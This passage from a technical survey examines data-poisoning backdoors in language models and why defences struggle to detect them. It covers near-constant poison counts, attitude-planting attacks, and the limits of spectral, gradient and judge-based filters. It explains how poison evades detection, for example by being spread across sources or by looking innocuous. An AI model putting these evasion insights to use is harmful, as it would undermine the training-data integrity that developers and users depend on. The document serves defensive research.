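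A defender with trusted clean images can set the threshold by choosing what share of clean images to accept losing, as RPP does. A 1% loss on CIFAR-10 would mean discarding about 500 clean images, regardless of the amount of poison. The trusted images should be part of the first training run, since leaving them out probably raised RPP's false alarm rate. A separate threshold for each class would protect small classes better, but requires enough trusted images in every class.

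The defender can then retrain with several thresholds and compare accuracy on each class and on any rare subgroups that matter for the model's use. A sharp drop suggests the filter is removing images the model needs. This comparison cannot show whether the backdoor is gone. Inspecting a random sample of the removed images may reveal false labels, as well as rare clean images that the defender should put back.

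## Language models: no fixed classes and a tiny poisoned share

Most of the filters described so far compare examples that share a label, and they were usually tested with poison making up at least a few tenths of a per cent of the dataset. Training data for language models often meets neither condition. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in billions of tokens of text without class labels, mostly from the web. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of requests and responses. Many also use preference data, which are pairs of responses with the better one marked.

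### About 250 documents at every size

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be hundreds of millions of tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other 36, all from the two smaller sizes, trained on either half or twice that amount. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

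The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by more than 50. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough for both.

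Fine-tuning gave similar results. One backdoor made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German. Its success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

Souly and colleagues did not test models with more than 13 billion parameters, data filtering, or complex behaviour such as harmful actions by an AI agent. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the full training of a commercial assistant. In a small simulation, they fine-tuned a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model to answer German questions in English, and its German backdoor almost disappeared.

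Some poisoning attacks depend on the share of poisoned examples rather than the number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a favourable attitude towards a person, country or religion. Their attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000. The share probably matters here because a general attitude affects many responses, so clean examples can pull it back towards normal. By contrast, clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so it does little to weaken the rule attached to it.

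### Spectral detection with a fixed number of poisoned points

Tran and colleagues' lemma guarantees separation along the top eigenvector if the squared gap between the clean and poisoned centres is at least 6σ²/ε. With m poisoned points among n, ε is m/n, and the condition becomes

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²n/m

If m stays fixed, the required gap grows with the square root of n. The table applies this to 250 poisoned documents, which contain about 420,000 tokens in total.

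| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Gap required by the lemma |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 410σ |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 760σ |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 1,400σ |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,900σ |

For 250 poisoned images in one CIFAR-10 class, the required gap is only about 11σ.

These are shares of tokens, but a defender would probably score whole documents. The poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens. If clean documents are equally long, the poisoned share of documents is the same as the poisoned share of tokens. If clean documents average 1,000 tokens, the poisoned share of documents in the largest dataset is about 0.0001%, and the required gap rises to 2,500σ.

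A better constant in the lemma would not help much here. The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the method worked on CIFAR-10 with smaller gaps than it requires, but the gap needed for language models is still very large. Poison adds about ε‖Δ‖² to the variance along the gap. This equals σ², the largest variance of clean documents in any direction, only when the gap is σ/√ε, or about 790σ. A gap of 100σ adds only 1.6% of σ², so the top eigenvector would point towards the poison only if clean documents already varied almost as much in that direction as in their most variable one.

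A gap of 1,900σ would also make the method unnecessary, because a simple distance filter would catch the poison. With 4,096 features, clean points typically lie no more than about 64σ from their centre, and the poison would be about 30 times as far away.

The theorem by Wang, Hayase and colleagues for robust whitening, the basis of SPECTRE, requires a gap that only about doubles when the poisoned share falls from 5% to 0.00016%, provided the poison itself varies little. But it also requires on the order of d²/ε³ points. With 100 features and the smaller share, that is about 2 × 10²¹ points, or roughly ten billion times the number of tokens in the largest dataset. Collecting more clean data increases the shortfall, because with a fixed number of poisoned points the requirement grows with the cube of the dataset size.

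### Groups that could stand in for classes

A defender can raise the poisoned share by searching smaller groups of text, just as image filters search one class at a time. The defender could group examples by source, topic, task or type of response.

Wikipedia, for example, supplies 0.067% of the documents in one modern pretraining dataset, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). If all the poison entered through a source of that size, its share of that source would be about 1,500 times its share of the whole dataset. A share of 0.00016% would become 0.24%, and the gap the lemma requires would fall from 1,900σ to 50σ. However, most pretraining text comes from broad collections of web pages, and an attacker could spread the poison across many sites.

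The choice of group can also make the poisoned share too high. In one of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Half of the harmful requests in the training data had the trigger and a harmful answer, and the other half had a refusal. The table shows how grouping would affect a dataset of 10,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones.

| Group | Examples | Poisoned share |
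|---|---:|---:|
| Whole dataset | 10,000 | 1% |
| Requests with an answer | 9,900 | 1% |
| Harmful requests | 200 | 50% |
| Harmful requests with an answer | 100 | 100% |

Grouping by type of response barely changes the poisoned share. Grouping by topic raises it to 50%, where the top-eigenvector score fails. Grouping by both puts the poisoned examples in a group with no clean examples for comparison. A person would still notice that this group should not exist in a safety dataset, but an outlier score computed within it would not reveal this.

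The same problem can arise with tasks. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) concerns task-level poisoning of models fine-tuned to follow instructions. If every example of a task is poisoned, a defender must compare that task with others. Small groups are also harder to model statistically. For example, the 200 harmful requests in the table are far too few to estimate the covariance of thousands of features.

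### Searching fine-tuning data

Several recent detectors score individual fine-tuning examples. *GradSentry* uses the gradient of the model's output layer, the matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for every possible next token. It finds the gradient's 16 largest singular values, divides each by their sum to get p₁ to p₁₆, and computes

H = −Σ p_j log p_j / log 16

H is near 0 if one direction dominates the gradient and near 1 if the gradient is spread evenly over all 16. The method flags examples with a high H because, according to the paper, a poisoned example has to teach both the normal task and the attacker's response, which spreads its gradient over more directions.

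The experiments used Llama 2 7B, four question-answering datasets and four attacks, with 10% of each dataset poisoned. The table compares GradSentry with two methods that look for clusters. The last column is derived from the published detection scores.

| Method | What it examines | Poison caught | Clean share of flagged examples |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GradSentry | Each example's gradient | 100% | 0.2–46% |
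| CUBE | Clusters of hidden states | 98–100% | 45–81% |
| GraCeFul | Clusters of gradients | 89–100% | about 0% |

GradSentry wrongly flagged 8–10% of the clean examples on the WebQA dataset, but at most 0.6% on the other three datasets. GraCeFul missed about 11% of the poisoned examples on WebQA, but those were too few to plant a working backdoor.

These attacks may have been easy to detect, because they all added the same text, containing a malicious link, to the answer. A search for repeated text might have found them too. The added text also makes answers longer, and length alone could raise H. The output layer's gradient is a sum with one term per token, and each term has only one non-zero singular value. H is therefore about zero for a one-token answer but can be high for a longer one. If H partly measures length, it will be less useful where genuine responses are long.

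Detectors did much worse when the poison had no explicit trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* tested spectral signatures on three models with up to 20% poison of this kind. The best F1 score was 0.34, barely above the 0.33 that flagging every example would give at 20% poison.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested anomaly detectors and a language model judge on data with 2% poison. The poisoned examples were ordinary-looking requests and responses on relevant topics. Most configurations found none of them. The best, an anomaly detector applied to the responses, had an F1 score of 0.378. The detectors flagged about as many examples as there were poisoned ones, so the best one caught roughly 38% of the poison, and about 62% of its flags were false alarms.

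Attacks on preference data may need little poison. *SAFER* (2025) cites work in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor in a language model. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested detectors on preference data for models that generate images from text. Whitened distance in a representation had an AUROC of 0.81, but it caught only 6% of the poison at a 1% false positive rate and 24% at a 5% rate. If 1% of the data were poisoned, about 5% of the examples flagged at the higher rate would be poison. Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector, did worse than guessing.

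Data attribution can do much better, but it needs a bad output that someone has already seen. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* describes each example by two vectors, the hidden state at the end of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response. The first summarises the request, and the second gives the change needed to start the response. The method ranks training examples by their similarity to the bad output. With 5% of the examples poisoned, this ranking was almost perfectly precise, while older attribution methods reached only 4–8% precision, about the same as chance. Because the method uses only the first token of the response, it may work better on backdoors that change how a response begins than on ones that change it later.

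None of these detection experiments used pretraining data, where false positives would be a much larger problem. If documents average 1,680 tokens, the largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' experiments contains about 155 million documents. Even *GradSentry*'s lowest false positive rate, about 0.02%, would produce about 30,000 false alarms in a dataset of that size with 250 poisoned documents. Its usual threshold also requires the scores of clean and poisoned examples to form separate peaks, and 250 documents would not create a visible peak.

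Low precision matters less if the defender only wants to delete the flagged documents, since losing 30,000 out of 155 million would hardly affect the model. The filter also would not have to catch every poisoned document. Removing 150 of the 250 would leave 100, the number that failed to plant the backdoor. But if the attacker had added 1,000, the filter would have to remove 900 to leave 100.

### Poison without suspicious examples

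Filters that inspect the text work only if at least some poisoned examples look suspicious. Draganov and colleagues' attack breaks this assumption because its examples are short, ordinary answers to everyday requests. The model picks up the intended attitude only after training on many of them.

In an initial test on an ordinary backdoor, a filter based on word frequencies and a language model acting as a judge both caught all the poison. On the new attack, neither flagged more than 5.8% of the examples, even when the defender knew the target and how the attack worked. The basic versions of the same filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so these detections were probably little better than false alarms. Rewriting every response with another model weakened the attack in most cases but did not reliably stop it.

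They also tried three of the filters developed for images. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, after training on the filtered data, named the target when asked about its favourites.

| Filter | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
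| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Classifier trained on known poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE did about as well as random removal, but this was not a fair test of either. Every example in these datasets came from the poisoned source, so the methods had no clean majority to compare against. The representations also came from a separate model that had not trained on the poison, whereas on images these methods rely on training to amplify the difference between clean and poisoned examples.

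The judge's failure is more informative, because the judge did not need most of the examples to be clean. It also failed on a version of the attack in which half of the 50,000 examples were clean and the attitude appeared mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan.

Questioning the trained models worked better. A judge found something wrong in every test of models with the general attitude, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. The judge did substantially worse when the attitude depended on a trigger.

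### Traces in hidden states

A defender can also look for the effects of poison inside the trained model. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) measures how fine-tuning has shifted a model's hidden states on a set of unlabelled prompts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into simpler features, to ignore changes that reflect only writing style. With 1% of the fine-tuning examples poisoned, the method separated contaminated models from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000 across four model architectures, and raised no false alarms on harmless fine-tuning. Harmful behaviour did not appear in the models' text until contamination exceeded 7.5%. The AUROC is for classifying whole models, so it does not measure how well a defender could find the poisoned examples.

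There is also a theoretical reason to expect some trace in hidden states. Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, studies models that reason in hidden states instead of words, and states a proposition about models with a linear readout. Such a model gives each answer y the score ⟨W_y, h⟩, where h is the final hidden state and W_y is a list of weights, and chooses the answer with the highest score. If the attack success rate and clean accuracy are both above zero, the direction

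v = W_(y\*) − W_ŷ

separates at least one triggered hidden state from one clean one. Here y\* is the attacker's answer and ŷ is the correct one.

If both inputs have the same correct answer, ŷ, then y\* scores higher than ŷ when the attack works, so ⟨v, h⟩ is positive. When the model answers a clean input correctly, ŷ scores higher and ⟨v, h⟩ is negative. This holds for every such input, so if the attack works on 99% of triggered inputs and the model answers 99% of clean ones correctly, v separates at least 99% of each group.

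This is of limited use for filtering because the defender would have to know both answers, and a backdoor that produces gibberish has no single y\*. More importantly, v only describes the model's choice between two answers. In an image classifier with a linear final layer, it would separate trucks with the trigger from trucks without it, but real deer would fall on the same side as the triggered trucks. A filter has to separate the poisoned trucks from the real deer, and the proposition does not guarantee that any direction does this.
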